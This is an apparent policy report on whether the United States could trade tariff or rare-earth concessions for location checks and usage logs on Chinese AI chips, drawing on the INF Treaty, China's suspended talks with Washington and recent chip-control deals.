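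On 28 February 1987 the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov handed his American counterpart, Max Kampelman, a new text proposing to take medium-range missiles in Europe "out of the block of issues" and conclude a separate agreement on them. Moscow asked for nothing on SDI in return. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* reproduces the text.

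The Soviet Union then made more concessions. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Moscow agreed to scrap its newly deployed Oka missiles, and in July Gorbachev accepted the elimination of intermediate-range missiles worldwide. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile plants.

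The link delayed a treaty by about four and a half months, from Reykjavik to Vorontsov's text. The delay appears to have gained Moscow nothing, because Moscow later accepted a broader ban on these missiles than it had offered at Reykjavik and got no limit on SDI. Still, each side may have learned something about the other from the link. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev knew that Reagan would give up a historic agreement to keep SDI, which the Soviet side might not have believed without testing him.

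A better argument for the package is that it required negotiators to discuss terms for every part, including the removal of the missiles from Europe, and those terms outlasted the package. Reagan also acknowledged in his directive that the two leaders had "narrowed substantially" their differences at Reykjavik. If Gorbachev had raised only intermediate-range missiles, he might have had less reason to offer so much on them. But the governments had been moving towards an interim agreement before the summit and might have reached similar terms without the link.

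Democrats had also won the Senate in November 1986 and were likely to restrain spending on SDI. By February, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, was arguing in Moscow that SDI would never work well enough to justify holding up arms cuts. If Soviet leaders had come to fear SDI less, they could drop the link without giving up much.

The long-range missiles are a useful comparison because Moscow continued to link talks on them to missile defence. It dropped that condition only in 1989, and the two presidents signed a treaty on those weapons in 1991. Long-range forces were more complicated to negotiate, so the link does not explain the whole delay, but the order of events suggests that separating the two issues helped.

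The INF Treaty then lasted 31 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and repeated crises between the remaining parties. The United States withdrew in 2019 mainly over compliance with the treaty itself, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### The talks China suspended over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), published on 5 August, listed eight measures in China's response. China canceled three kinds of military talks and suspended talks on climate change, along with cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. The announcement set no conditions for resuming any of them.

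Two years later China suspended another set of talks, on nuclear arms control. American and Chinese officials had held the first round in November 2023. In the following months Washington approved four packages of military equipment for Taiwan, worth about $1 billion in total according to figures in Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). On 17 July 2024 a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had decided "to hold off discussion" on a second round because of the arms sales. This time China set a condition, that "the US must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

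| Activity | China stopped it | It resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | 5 August 2022 | by 16 November 2022 | over 3 months |
| Cooperation on illegal drugs | 5 August 2022 | 15 November 2023 | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | 5 August 2022 | 8 January 2024 | 17 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | 5 August 2022 | 9 September 2024 | 25 months |
| Nuclear arms control consultations | 17 July 2024 (announced) | not by early December 2026 | over 28 months |

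Each restart followed a meeting between the presidents. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and agreed to let senior officials "maintain communication" on climate and other issues, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022). Within two days the American climate envoy, John Kerry, confirmed that formal talks had resumed, CNN's *Kerry* (2022) reports. At their summit in California a year later, the leaders welcomed the return of military talks and drug cooperation, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024) reports that the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. The regional commanders did not speak until September, in what Bloomberg's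 *Chinese, US Military Chiefs for South China Sea Hold Call* (2024) describes as their first conversation since the suspension.

Washington made no known concession on Taiwan to restart any of these talks, and Biden restated at both summits that American policy had not changed. He also could not have reversed a visit that was already over, so the 2022 suspensions worked as a punishment that Beijing could end when it chose.

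Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift an export control before they would work with it again on fentanyl. BIS had put a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on its Entity List in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. In August 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published a letter protesting that Beijing was linking unrelated issues. The administration delisted the institute anyway on 16 November, the day after the California summit. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) reports that the State Department called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation. A US official later testified that China had been "not willing" to cooperate while the institute was on the list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*.

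That exchange makes it harder to describe the London talks in 2025 as a break with the Biden administration's refusal to bargain over export controls. The concession was small, but Beijing had obtained it by suspending talks and then demanding something in return for resuming them. China did much the same with magnet exports in 2025.

The nuclear talks have stayed suspended longest, probably for two reasons. The United States still sells arms to Taiwan, and US law commits it to providing the island with defensive weapons, so no president can easily meet China's condition. The talks also seem to matter less to Beijing, which has traditionally refused arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals. Climate talks, by contrast, resumed during a UN conference where China had its own reasons to look cooperative.

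Talks showed some signs of resuming in late 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet contacts over an American allegation that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. In October, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was open to consultations if the United States respected China's key interests, wording close to that of 2024. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi's statement omitted the old demand for deep cuts first, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits on weapons in the leaders' joint text.

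### What carries over to chips

In the Soviet trade case, Congress kept its emigration condition but cut the credits that might have persuaded Moscow to accept it. Congress could similarly remove a reward from a chip deal by passing the MATCH Act, which would stop negotiators from offering chipmaking equipment. A president could still offer tariff cuts, but Chinese negotiators might doubt the offer, as Soviet negotiators did, because Congress can take back part of what a president promises.

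Publicity might also matter as much to Beijing as it did to Moscow. Soviet officials let 35,000 Jews leave in 1973 without admitting to any bargain, and publicly repudiated the 1974 understanding. Beijing likewise considers location checks on chips in Chinese data centres its own affair. Huawei could perhaps introduce them as protection against theft, so that nobody had to describe them as an American demand. However, the United States would find such a quiet arrangement harder to verify than emigration. Emigrants could be counted when they arrived in Israel or New York without Moscow's help, but every location check needs Chinese cooperation.

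The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent for settling one issue separately once it is ready for agreement. This worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the missiles gone, whatever happened to the Strategic Defense Initiative. China has no similar interest in American checks on Huawei's chips. If Washington separated those checks from tariffs and minerals, Beijing would have little reason to agree to them, unless they also applied to American chips or helped enforce an AI agreement that China wanted.

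Inspection was also easier in 1987 than it would be for AI chips, because missiles are large and destroying them is permanent. A van can carry hundreds of chips past a factory gate, and Huawei could remove a firmware function with another update.

China's suspensions are the closest precedent for how a chip deal might be interrupted. Talks can resume more or less where they stopped, but if China switched off location checks for 17 months, as long as the gap in defence policy talks, the first new readings would show only where the chips were that day. A chip that kept a signed log of its own work could fill part of the gap, provided its owner had not tampered with it. If the chips depended on usage licences instead, suspending cooperation would soon hurt China, which gives Beijing a good reason to refuse such licences.

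Disputes over Taiwan led to all of these suspensions. When China's foreign ministry spokesman explained the halt to nuclear talks in July 2024, he also condemned US chip controls but announced no response to them. Beijing has since used its mineral exports as leverage against chip controls, though in November 2026 it chose to wait instead. Keeping a chip deal separate from tariffs would protect it from trade disputes but not from disputes over Taiwan, since US negotiators could not promise that the next Speaker of the House would stay away from Taipei.

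## What a trade of chip features for tariff or mineral concessions would need

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have offered trade concessions in exchange for a feature on Chinese AI chips. The hypothetical deal below illustrates the difficulties. China adds location checks and signed usage logs to its new AI chips, and the United States cuts tariffs in return. The tariff cut could start within days, but on plausible assumptions, chips with these features would provide only a little over a third of the computing power in China after four years.

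### What researchers have proposed

The closest proposal is the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It would loosen restrictions on advanced chips for countries that give verifiable assurances, and the paper argues that this would at least offer China a path that current export controls do not. But the reward is access to chips, which Beijing no longer seems to want very much. After the May 2026 summit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026).

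*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs above a set amount of computation and keep any group of more than about 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access at first, and functions on the chips would later replace some inspections. To attract other countries, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, or threaten sanctions and visa bans. The United States and China would join because they feared superintelligence, so the draft does not rely on tariff cuts to persuade them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

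Most of this literature concentrates on whether verification would work. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification. They do not analyse commercial and sovereignty objections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) does address why leading AI nations would accept verification in their own chips, and considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering. It suggests that development banks could subsidise such chips for hospitals and schools. That might attract countries that buy AI chips, but it offers little to China, which makes its own.

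Some also oppose giving China anything in return. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues against loosening export controls in exchange for promises on AI safety. He recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to AI talks with China in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Tariff relief would avoid part of his objection, because selling Americans more toys, for example, would not help China train better models. It would not address the rest, since he also expects that China would break a safety agreement and that nobody could verify one.

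None of these works proposes trading tariff relief or mineral supplies for features on Chinese chips, and no other proposal from 2025 or 2026 is known to do so.

### An illustrative package

Suppose the two governments sign the following deal in January 2027.

- Huawei and other Chinese designers add location verification to every new data-centre AI chip above an agreed performance level. Each chip also keeps a signed log of how much computing it has done.
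- A joint Chinese and American team runs the servers that check the chips.
- The United States cuts its tariffs by 10 percentage points on $30 billion a year of Chinese goods.
- Either government can end its part if the other stops performing.

The $30 billion is the same amount as in the September 2026 tariff arrangement described in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026). The United States has already promised those cuts in return for Chinese cuts on American goods, so this package would need another $30 billion.

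The checks would be more useful for finding large clusters, counting chips and noticing exports to other countries than for confirming that a Huawei chip is in China, which American officials would already expect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's computing power, including what it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work Chinese AI companies need to do, is almost the same, but both rely on a lot of guesswork. The usage logs would matter most if the two countries later agreed to limit some kinds of AI training. Without such an agreement, the United States would be making concessions for information it could do little with.

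### How slowly the features would spread

A tariff cut can take effect within days and a mineral licence within weeks, but a chip feature needs at least new firmware, and a more robust one needs new hardware. A hardware feature reaches data centres only as they install new chips, and their old chips keep working without it.

The timeline below rests on these assumptions:

- **Starting stock.** China has 3 million H100-equivalents on its own territory when the deal starts. ChinaTalk's figures give about 0.9 million in Chinese chips and 0.9 million in foreign ones, bought legally or smuggled. Another 0.9 million is Huawei's production in 2026, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI, and 0.3 million is a guess for foreign chips that arrived that year.
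- **Growth.** Each year adds 1 million in Chinese chips, roughly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. Foreign chips add 0.3 million a year, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025.
- **Start of the feature.** All new Chinese chips have a firmware version after one year, or a hardware version after two.
- **Retirement.** No chips wear out or leave the country.

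| Time since signing | Total stock (H100-equivalents) | Firmware on new chips | Hardware on new chips | Firmware on new and older Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.3 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 5.6 million | 18% | 0% | 68% |
| 4 years | 8.2 million | 37% | 24% | 71% |

After four years, for example, three years of production with the firmware version would yield 3 million H100-equivalents, or 37% of 8.2 million. The last column assumes that Huawei and its competitors update all their earlier chips during the second year.

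The one-year delay comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who examined verification methods that could be ready for American chips in about a year. Huawei might need longer. A hardware change agreed in January 2027 might reach the Ascend 970, which Huawei plans to ship in late 2028, but that may be optimistic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a report that such mechanisms may take several years to develop and deploy.

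The results also depend on the share of China's new computing power that comes from Chinese chips, assumed here to be 77%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gives a lower share, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia still shipped more AI chips in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of 90%. If total growth stayed the same, a 50% share would lower the four-year figure for firmware on new chips from 37% to 24%, and a 90% share would raise it to 43%.

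Much faster growth in production would raise the share of the stock with the feature more. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If production stayed at 1 million a year until then, about 73% of the stock would have the feature by the end of 2030.

Even a high percentage could miss the most important chips. According to Li's headline, Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend. The package covers none of those Nvidia chips, nor the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that, by ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies rent abroad.

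Updating older Chinese chips would therefore do more in the first few years than anything Huawei could add to new ones. It would work only if those chips already had a protected key and a way to stop owners from reinstalling old firmware, and it is unclear whether they do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing chips, followed by a recall to retrofit some of them. Aarne and Petrie expect the census could cover most chips, because a few companies own them, but acknowledge that governments could make those companies falsify their records.

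### Taking a concession back

Each side would also want to know how fast the other could withdraw.

| Concession | Time to start | Time to withdraw | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariff cut | Days | Days, if the tariff is only suspended | Chinese exporters' earlier gains |
| Chinese magnet licences | Up to about nine weeks | Days | Magnets already delivered |
| Location check in firmware | About a year | Days, by blocking the servers or updating the firmware | Locations already disclosed |
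| Location check in hardware | Two years or more | Days, by blocking the servers | Locations disclosed and parts on existing chips |

China could stop the checks almost as fast as the United States could restore a tariff. Washington could easily suspend the tariff again within the year, but Huawei would have spent a year of engineering on a function that no longer had a purpose. American military planners could also still use the data centre locations China had disclosed, because data centres are hard to move.

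China would have reason to worry about American reliability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy on chip exports "inconsistent and mercurial" when describing the experience of American allies. If the Netherlands and Japan find it hard to plan around US decisions, Huawei would be unwise to design a chip that depends on one.

The United States would worry instead that the other side might go back on the deal. Aarne and Petrie note that nothing could stop a country with its own chip industry from going back to making chips without the agreed protections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds a similar weakness in export controls shared by several countries, which seem difficult to protect against a member that later changes its mind. In the illustration, American officials might notice such a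 change only when the number of new chips reporting fell.

### What a tariff cut is worth

A 10-point cut on $30 billion of goods saves $3 billion a year in duties at the current volume of trade:

$30 billion × 0.10 = $3 billion.

American importers pay those duties, so China gains only the part that reaches its exporters through higher prices or larger sales. If exporters received half, the cut would be worth $1.5 billion a year to them. Economists could dispute that share, but they would have price and sales data to study.

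Chip access has also had a price. For example, Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the charge on H200s bound for China. Nobody has bought or sold a location check on another country's chips, so chip features have no comparable price.

The engineering cost is a poor guide to what Beijing would demand in return. Avellar and Grunewald cite at most $12.5 million a year to run the servers for American chips, about 0.4% of the $3 billion. If cost were the only obstacle, China would accept at once. Beijing's demands would depend on how it judged the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials feared losing $300 billion if an enemy used the location data to attack or cut off China's data centres.

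| Added chance of that loss each year | Expected yearly cost to China |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 billion |
| 1% | $3 billion |
| 5% | $15 billion |

Even if Chinese exporters received the full $3 billion, the deal would strongly favor China in the first row and badly hurt it in the last. No published figures could show which row is right, and officials in Beijing would have no reason to reveal their own estimate. The gains from lower tariffs would go to makers of toys and small appliances, while Huawei and China's security agencies would bear the risk.

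The value to the United States is just as uncertain. A check that revealed a secret project to train a dangerous model could be worth far more than $3 billion, but one that confirmed what satellites already showed would be worth almost nothing.

### Evidence before payment

Beijing could confirm the tariff cut by reading the published order, but Washington would have a harder time confirming the chip feature, because a chip can include it and still send false reports. Washington would want to examine the design, test finished chips and monitor reports from some of them for a while before lowering any tariff.

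Testing a random sample would catch cheating on a large scale. If inspectors test a fraction p of all chips and n chips have a hidden flaw, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one device in a thousand, which would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only about a 10% chance of exposing a batch of 100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, so inspectors would need to test about 1,500. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, the sample would cost $30 million, which is small next to the tariff cut.

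Sampling can't detect chips that Huawei never declared, so inspectors would need to count production at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. But Huawei's chips increasingly come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that the United States is trying to hold back with export controls. China would be reluctant to let American inspectors study SMIC's production lines. Satellites could help find undeclared chips after installation, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A country could evade detection by spreading undeclared chips among smaller sites.

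Export controls do not provide this sort of evidence even about American chips once a company has sold them abroad, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes.

China would also need evidence, mainly that the design contained no hidden American function. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and suggest that rival countries could jointly design the security parts and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each chip could have two security processors, one from each side, and lock if their outputs disagreed. Locking would be a poor choice here, because an American part that could lock a Huawei chip is very close to the remote shutdown that China's internet regulator complained about in 2025. The processors could instead report a disagreement without locking the chip, which would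 be enough for a location check.

All this evidence would take months to collect. McGuire's view that no AI agreement with China could be verified may turn out to be right for strict limits on training, but it is too strong for a location check, where partial evidence is still useful. However, if the United States delivers its side of the trade only after seeing the evidence, China has to do a year or more of work before it gets anything in return.

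### Adding magnets to the package

In a variant, China also gives American magnet buyers general licences for the length of the deal, and the United States doubles the tariff cut to 20 percentage points, worth up to $6 billion a year in duties.

Within weeks, this would give Washington something it wants. China can ship magnets while Huawei is still writing firmware, and monthly customs data would show whether China was delivering. A president could therefore defend the deal at home before any chip had reported its location.

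The early magnet supply would also make the chip half of the deal harder to enforce. By the end of the first year, American factories would depend on the new magnets, and no chip would carry the feature yet. If Huawei then asked for another year, the United States could restore part of the tariff, but China could respond by slowing magnet licences, so Washington would probably accept the delay. Linking the two subjects helps enforcement only if each side is willing to end both arrangements, which would be hard for an American government short of magnets.

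The balance might improve with time. The United States should depend less on Chinese licences as refineries open elsewhere, and more Chinese chips would have the feature. This gives China a reason to trade its mineral leverage soon. It also means the deal would be most fragile in its first two or three years, when few chips would have the feature.

### Clauses that might protect the deal

Negotiators could put the chip terms in a separate annex with its own rules for complaints and withdrawal. A broken promise on soybeans would then give neither government legal grounds to stop the chip checks. But an annex cannot make governments think about the subjects separately. China's gallium and germanium pause, for example, had a separate deadline only until November 2026, when Beijing aligned it with the rest of the truce.

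Exchanging concessions in stages would reduce what each side could lose. The United States might cut the tariff by 2 points when inspectors approve the design, then by 2 more each time another quarter of new Chinese chips starts reporting. Each cut would save $0.6 billion a year in duties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly judged that H200 sales would have far less dramatic effects if Washington limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage. Stages would also make punishment more believable, since restoring 2 points of tariff is much easier than ending a whole trade deal. This is probably the most useful protection, because it relies least on either government's restraint. Its main weakness is that both governments must agree at every step that China has done its part, so a dispute over a few thousand chips that aren't reporting could delay the next cut. China would also receive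 the smallest reward while Huawei was doing the most work.

A notice period could require either government to wait, say, six months before ending its part. This would prevent a sudden break made in anger and give the presidents time to meet. It would protect less well against planned cheating, because it would be hard to enforce on the chip side. China could block the servers on the first day, call it a technical fault, and move chips before anyone could check them again.

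The two governments could also promise not to retaliate over unrelated disputes, so that neither would stop the checks because of Taiwan or raise the tariff because of a quarrel about farm goods. The promise would need an exception allowing the United States to restore the tariff if the chips stop reporting. The larger problem is that retaliation is hard to prove, because it depends on motive. China has never had to admit that slow magnet licences were retaliation, and slow repairs to a verification server would be just as easy to explain away.

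Finally, the chip deal could last much longer than the truce, which the governments most recently extended by two months. Huawei would be unlikely to start work on the basis of a two-month promise, and the timeline suggests a term of at least five years. Washington might object that short deadlines give it more leverage, but ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argued that even Washington's 90-day tariff pause was losing credibility as leverage. The main weakness of a long deal is that it would outlast the president who signed it. Trump leaves office in January 2029, two years after the deal in the illustration begins. By then about 18% of China's computing stock would carry the firmware version, and the next president could restore the tariff. Congress could make that harder by writing the tariff cut into law, but it would have to vote for lower tariffs on China in return for a feature that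 most Chinese chips did not yet have.

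## Leverage or exposure: the arguments set against the cases

No government has tried such a package, so the evidence on linkage has to come from bargains over other things. In the table below, chip governance means American rules on chips and chip technology, and the baseline is the rules in force just before each dispute.

| Case | What each side gave | Who delivered first | How long it lasted | Chip governance afterwards | Chip feature involved? |
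|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet trade, 1972–75 | US offered ordinary tariffs and limited credits; Moscow denied giving assurances on emigration | Nobody | Never took effect | – | – |
| Missile treaty, 1986–87 | Moscow dropped its link to missile defence; both scrapped missiles | Soviet Union | 31 years | – | – |
| China's suspended talks, from 2022 | US made no known concession on Taiwan; China resumed most talks | China | Gaps of 3 to 25 months; nuclear talks still suspended | – | – |
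| Fentanyl, 2023 | US took a police institute off its Entity List; China resumed cooperation | Within a day of each other | In dispute again by 2025 | Unchanged | No |
| Geneva, May 2025 | Both cut tariffs; China promised to lift countermeasures | Both on the same day | Tariff pause extended to January 2027 | Stronger, through the separate Ascend guidance | No |
| London, June 2025 | US lifted software and ethane controls; China sped up magnet licences | China | Software controls have not returned; magnet supply fell again | Unchanged | No |
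| H20, July 2025 | US reopened sales; any Chinese concession is disputed | Disputed | Sales collapsed within months | Weaker | Only proposals, which Beijing opposed |
| Busan, October 2025 | US suspended the affiliates rule and cut a tariff; China suspended its October controls | China, by days | One year, extended to January 2027 | Weaker | No |
| H200, December 2025 | US licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips; no known Chinese concession | US | Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 | Weaker, with conditions | No |
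| Remote access rule, November 2026 | US gave nothing; China extended its minerals pause | China | Pause runs to January 2027 | Stronger | No |
| Chip Security Act, 2025–26 | No exchange with China | – | Not yet law | Stronger if passed | Possibly, on exported US chips |

Neither government traded anything for a chip feature in any of these cases, so the cases are direct evidence about chip access but only indirect evidence about chip features.

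### Who defends trading chip rules, and who objects

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended bargaining with export controls in June 2025. According to Fox Business' *Treasury secretary reveals 'peace deals' with China*, he said the United States "held back some vital supplies" because magnets had arrived more slowly than China had agreed, and that the result was a "de-escalation". On this view, a government can use an export control like a tariff, imposing it to change the other side's behaviour and lifting it once that happens.

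Officials also defended selling China weaker chips on grounds that did not depend on getting anything in return. Fortune (2025) quotes Bessent as saying he did not want Huawei "to have a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

The same officials sometimes denied that they were bargaining. Lutnick had said that the Stockholm talks of July 2025 would cover where to draw the line on export controls. After the talks, Bessent told reporters that "there's nothing that's being exchanged for anything" (International Trade Today, 2025). In a transcript published by Geopolitechs, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that the only export controls the negotiators had discussed that day were China's. Either the agenda changed or the officials had not agreed on what to say.

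Opposition to bargaining over export controls predates Trump's second term and comes from both parties. In August 2023 a letter to President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published by the office of Republican Senator Bill Hagerty (2023), said that export control policy towards China "should not be up for negotiation, period". The letter objected even to a joint working group, because China had "dangled" such groups for years as though they were concessions. In a November 2025 letter published by Senator Wyden's office, a group of Democratic senators complained that the administration had announced the affiliates rule and "traded it away" just over a month later.

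The House Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks gave fuller reasons in their July 2025 letter to Lutnick, arguing that bargaining undermines the purpose of controls, makes them less credible and makes it harder to work with allies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025). They also objected that Trump had reversed the H20 decision after meeting Nvidia's chief executive. They wrote that other countries would conclude that "the right corporate leader" could get any security policy changed.

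Twenty security specialists and former officials also urged Lutnick to keep blocking the H20. They argued, according to MacKenzie in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, that the chip would speed up China's work on advanced AI and benefit the Chinese military. *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales* names Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as one of the signatories. They wrote, "This is not a question of trade." If they are right, the US should not allow H20 sales in exchange for any quantity of magnets.

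Some analysts would trade chip access, but on different terms. The Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in 2025, would offer chips in return for verifiable assurances. The Carnegie Endowment judged that H200 sales would do less harm if Washington limited them and used each shipment as leverage. Researchers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) thought the administration should have got more in return for its chips, including from the Gulf states.

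A Just Security article suggests never bargaining over "foundational" controls, which protect long-term security, but letting negotiators trade away "transactional" controls, which the government imposed to gain leverage. It also proposes lifting controls on old products that are now widely available elsewhere, such as certain machine tools.

This distinction would be hard to maintain. BIS presented the affiliates rule as necessary for national security, which makes it sound foundational, but suspended it six weeks later. If Washington published a reliable list, Beijing would learn which controls it could expect to see lifted if it waited. It would also have little reason to make concessions for machine tools that it can buy from someone else.

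Chinese officials regard most American chip controls as wrongs for the United States to correct, so they see no reason to offer anything in return for their removal. In a statement translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), MOFCOM urged Washington to abandon its "zero-sum mentality" and keep lifting restrictions. It also complained that the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips distorted competition. But MOFCOM acknowledged that the United States had "reciprocally lifted" restrictions after the London talks, so it does accept exchanges when both sides are removing recent measures.

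According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry called the remote access rule "long-arm jurisdiction" in November 2026, meaning the use of American law to control business between other countries. A location check that Washington designed for Ascend chips would provoke the same complaint and the fear of backdoors that China's internet regulator raised over the H20.

### Who gave up more

On chip rules alone, Washington gave up more than Beijing. China has kept its April 2025 rare earth licensing system through every deal, while the United States has begun licensing the H200 and suspended the affiliates rule. The main US control that has tightened is the remote access rule.

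Greer's account of the Stockholm talks supports this reading. Asked to name China's biggest concession so far, he said, "they blocked all of their rare earth magnets and now we're getting them." China's main concession had therefore been to restore a trade that had needed no licences four months earlier.

The H20 decision was also a concession that China had wanted. MOFCOM said Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, but Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Chinese officials had "requested and urged" the company to obtain licences. Washington made the offer without an agreement on what China would give in return, and the offer lost most of its value within weeks.

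Defenders of the deals can reply that these concessions gave up little. BIS withdrew the software letters after about five weeks, and only tens of thousands of H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Washington kept its controls on Blackwell chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment. China also made concessions on other subjects, such as soybeans and aircraft, and in November 2026 it extended its minerals pause without any known American concession.

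That reply is persuasive about the size of the losses but less so about leverage. China twice got the United States to withdraw a technology control by restricting minerals or threatening to. The United States has had no comparable success in getting China to give up a lasting control, let alone accept a new obligation such as a location check.

### How long each side's hold will last

China's hold over magnets will probably last longer than America's hold over AI chips. The rare-earth figures below come from the IEA and Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook Top Predictions for 2026* (2026). The chip figures come from Epoch AI, Li and Tom's Hardware.

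| | Latest figure | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Sintered magnets made outside China | 6% of world output (2024) | Existing plants, even with planned expansions, would meet well below 20% of demand outside China in 2035 |
| Magnet rare earths refined outside China | about 15% of world output (2025) | about 30% by 2035 if projects open on schedule |
| Dysprosium and terbium refined outside China | under 1% in recent years | Possible bottleneck for new magnet plants |
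| Huawei's AI chip output | 0.9 million H100-equivalents (2026) | about 1 million in 2028 with only Chinese memory; at least 12 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario |
| Chinese companies' share of the AI chip market in China | over 50% (2026) | 90% in one forecast |

New American magnet plants are still small. EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026) reports that a plant in Oklahoma made its first sale in September 2026 and is due to add a production line by mid-2027, raising its capacity to 1,200 tonnes a year. China shipped 406 tonnes of magnets to the United States in March 2026, so a year's output at that capacity would replace about three months of those imports. Adamas Intelligence describes companies that hope to make 10,000 tonnes a year, roughly twice China's direct shipments at the March rate.

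Such plants would still need dysprosium and terbium for magnets that have to work at high temperatures. Hsiao (2026), in *Controlled scarcity*, describes the United States as paying to build a parallel supply chain inside one company, MP Materials, while China tightens its control over the materials that matter most for defence. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, part of Finland's central bank, reports that in June 2026 China put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the owner of the Oklahoma plant, on its export control list. Beijing was restricting companies that might reduce American dependence on China.

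BOFIT also reports that the G7 countries want no single country outside the group to control more than 60% of rare-earth or magnet supply by 2030. The G7 would miss that target by at least five years on the IEA's projection for refining. Building enough mines, refineries and magnet plants to meet demand outside China would cost about $60 billion over a decade.

A stockpile could weaken China's hold much sooner. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. With a year's supply, an American president could wait out a cut-off like the one in spring 2025 instead of trading a chip rule to end it. But buyers would have to get most of the material from China, and MOFCOM could delay the export licences for those purchases too.

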